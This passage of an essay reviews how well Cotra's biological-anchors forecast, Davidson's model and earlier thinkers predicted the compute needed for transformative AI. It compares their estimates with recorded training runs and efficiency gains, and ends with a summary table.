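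Better algorithms account for most of the gap. Cotra and Davidson expected them to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Epoch measured a factor of 3. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of 65. Most of the rest comes from training runs getting longer each year, which neither Cotra nor Davidson had modelled.

If Cotra had used Hernandez and Brown's rate for image recognition unchanged, instead of deriving a slower one from it, the forecast would have had the compute needed falling 13-fold in five years, still far less than the roughly 240-fold implied by a threefold yearly gain. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy target by then, with the simplest improvements already made, and that efficiency improves faster at the frontier. The threefold gain is itself a rough figure, since the measured rates vary widely.

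Two critics had noticed the weakness in Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. Nostalgebraist remarked, almost in passing, that it rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed that progress would be faster, though he had two more years of data than Cotra. He also objected that Cotra had used single values for the halving times of compute prices and algorithmic requirements. Using a range for each would have raised the model's probability that transformative AI would arrive early.

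A commenter at Astral Codex Ten suggested instead that social pressure may have fixed the answer in advance, so that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. A reply, apparently from Alexander, said she had used the only suitable study and so had little room to choose. The commenter answered that her 2022 revisions made the date earlier by changing several other inputs, so she had room elsewhere. The revisions do show that she could have reached an earlier date, but nobody can tell from the model why she didn't.

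Crox's changes to Davidson's model moved its predicted date for AI that can do all human work from about 2040 to 2030. Alexander attributes the 2030 date to Epoch's numbers, but the faster growth in those numbers moved the date only to late 2034. The rest came from Crox's conclusion that Davidson had overestimated the compute needed for training by a factor of 5,000. He lowered the requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, counted with the methods of 2022. The lower figure depends on his guess that the best systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which he found hard to support with data. From that guess, he used Davidson's own assumptions to work out how much further there was to go.

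### Grok 4 among the anchors

To set Grok 4 beside Cotra's requirements, we have to multiply its compute by five years of gains in efficiency. The result depends heavily on the yearly gain:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over five years | Grok 4 with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Position among Cotra's medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | 10 | 5 × 10^27 | Half the lifetime anchor |
| 3 times | 240 | 10^29 | Ten times the lifetime anchor |
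| 6 times | 7,800 | 4 × 10^30 | Just under half the short-horizon anchor |
| 10 times | 100,000 | 5 × 10^31 | Five times the short-horizon anchor |

A gain of three to six times a year is a reasonable middle range. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about four in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. In that range, Grok 4 used 10 to 400 times the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor. The anchor was therefore too low, as she suspected when she gave it a weight of only 5%. The result also counts against Kokotajlo, whose reasoning in 2021 implied a 40% chance that less than 10^29 FLOP would be enough.

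The short-horizon anchor, with a median of 10^31 FLOP, is only now becoming testable. If the largest run of 2026 used 4 × 10^27 FLOP and training efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, that run was equivalent to 3 × 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is still below the median. If efficiency has instead grown sixfold every year, the run was equivalent to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, and developers have gone well past the median without producing transformative AI.

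Cotra gave her highest weight to the medium-horizon anchor, with a median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Even if transformative AI arrived soon, it would be uncertain how accurate that estimate was. Suppose a company builds it in mid-2028 with a training run of about 6 × 10^28 FLOP, after training compute has grown fivefold a year for three more years. If methods have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, the run would be equivalent to 4 × 10^32 FLOP with 2020 methods, and Cotra's median would be about seventy times too high. If they have become six times as efficient each year, it would be equivalent to 10^35 FLOP, and her median would be slightly too low but roughly right, even if her date was twenty years late.

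If Kosoy was right to doubt that old methods can reach new results however much compute they use, the converted figures are only a way of expressing progress.

### Horizon lengths and time horizons

Alexander tries to narrow down the anchors with METR's data. He argues that AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds and are working through tasks that take hours, yet they are not artificial general intelligence, so he considers the shortest of Cotra's horizons ruled out. He also thinks a horizon of years is unlikely to be necessary, because people can divide most long projects into shorter tasks. The AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, guesses that AI will start to improve itself seriously once it can handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months.

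This argument wrongly equates Cotra's horizon length, which describes the feedback a model gets during training, with METR's time horizon, which describes the tasks it can do afterwards. Until recently, most models got nearly all of their training from pretraining, with a signal at every token, yet some can now do tasks that take a person hours. If anything, this supports the short-horizon anchor, since it shows that frequent feedback on short steps can produce the ability to do longer tasks. To rule that anchor out, developers would have to use considerably more than the equivalent of 10^31 FLOP with 2020 methods and still fail to build transformative AI.

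In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens before its answer is graded. That gives one training signal for about forty minutes of text at human reading speed, which falls in Cotra's medium range of horizons. Reinforcement learning accounted for about 15% of DeepSeek-R1's total compute, and its share has probably grown since. The best guess is that transformative AI would need a mixture of horizons, with a compute requirement somewhere between the short and medium medians, which are a factor of 3,000 apart.

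Alexander replies that the choice hardly affects the date. That is more true now than in 2020. At the 3.6-fold annual growth Cotra expected, compute takes more than six years to grow by a factor of 3,000, but at 10.7-fold growth it takes less than three and a half. With faster growth, an error in the compute requirement shifts the forecast date less, though the requirement is still wrong by the same factor.

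### Was the forecast good apart from one number?

Overall, Alexander thinks that Cotra correctly expected steady progress from larger training runs, and that one badly estimated input ruined an otherwise good forecast. He thinks the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving the most plausible one near the middle. He grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before 2050, because either deep learning would succeed early or people would find something better. But no new method has yet overturned the old trends the way Yudkowsky seemed to predict.

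One critic of this defence argued that reasoning models are such a method. Progress sped up even though GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while earlier generations had used a hundred times as much as their predecessors. The critic also rejected the idea that bad anchors can cancel out. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, whose nervous systems had little to do with how people became intelligent. The critic compared Cotra to an economist whose forecast includes the second coming at one end and an alien landing at the other. The two may balance, but readers will wonder how the economist arrived at the figures in between.

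OpenAI's data support the critic on the first point, at least for 2023 to 2025. Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models, before any post-training, on a fixed sample of the company's code. Log-perplexity is the kind of error that the 2020 scaling laws predict. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years therefore came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

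Pretraining started to matter again in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then about seven times faster, by 0.156 a year. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. If the change is real, it favours Alexander, because OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in compute. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that automation played only a small part.

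The cost of reasoning also limits how far it can replace training. A commenter who defended Cotra pointed out that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so developers can't keep multiplying it as they multiplied training compute. The critic still seems right that reasoning is a real change in method. But reasoning came from the same large neural networks, on the same growing clusters, and is very different from the unfamiliar program that Yudkowsky once imagined on a desktop computer.

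Yudkowsky's deeper objection was that nobody could know in advance how much compute would be needed, and the record supports this. When OpenAI published its curve, he remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of error. Pachocki agrees that this was not clear beforehand. He expects further abilities to appear when log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but says OpenAI does not know what they will be. Cotra tried to get around this ignorance with her anchors, which gave a good idea of how much compute companies would be able to buy but left it very uncertain how much they would need.

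### The estimates and the record

In this table, "known methods" means methods developers had by late 2026. The entries for running compute are for one copy of Mistral Large 3, which is less capable than the minds most of these thinkers were considering.

| Thinker | Quantity | Estimate | Record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Storage for the imitation game | 10^9 bits | 5 × 10^12 bits | Too low, perhaps by much less than it appears |
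| Turing, 1950 | Speed for the imitation game | About 1,000 instructions per second | 8 × 10^10 FLOP/s at typing speed | Far too low |
| McCarthy, 2007 | Running compute, human-level AI | A computer of the 1970s | 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s | Far too low with known methods |
| Moravec, 1998 | Running compute, human-level AI | 10^14 operations per second | 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s | Plausible |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Running compute, human-level AI | 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second | 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s | Lower part plausible, upper part probably too high |
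| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Running compute, human-level AI | A desktop of 2008, perhaps of 1996 | 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s | Far too low with known methods, untested for others |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | Running compute, human-level AI | 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s | Probably far too high |
| Moravec, implied | Training compute | 10^23 FLOP | GPT-3 passed it in 2020 | Too low |
| Bostrom, implied | Training compute | Up to 10^26 FLOP | Grok 3 passed it in 2025 | Too low with known methods |
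| Hanson, 2011 | Resources behind AI progress | "Vast", no figure | One company spends $10 billion a quarter | Right direction, nothing exact to check |
| Cotra, 2020 | Largest training run by 2025 | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | About right |
| Cotra, 2020 | Yearly growth of effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times | Too low |
| Cotra, 2020, lifetime anchor | Training compute with 2020 methods | 10^28 FLOP | Grok 4: 10^29 to 4 × 10^30 | Too low |
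| Cotra, 2020, short horizon | Training compute with 2020 methods | 10^31 FLOP | Grok 4: 10^29 to 4 × 10^30 | Under test now |
| Cotra, 2020, medium horizon | Training compute with 2020 methods | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | Grok 4: 10^29 to 4 × 10^30 | Open |
| Davidson, 2023 | Training compute with 2022 methods | 10^36 FLOP | Grok 4: 10^28 to 10^29 | Open |
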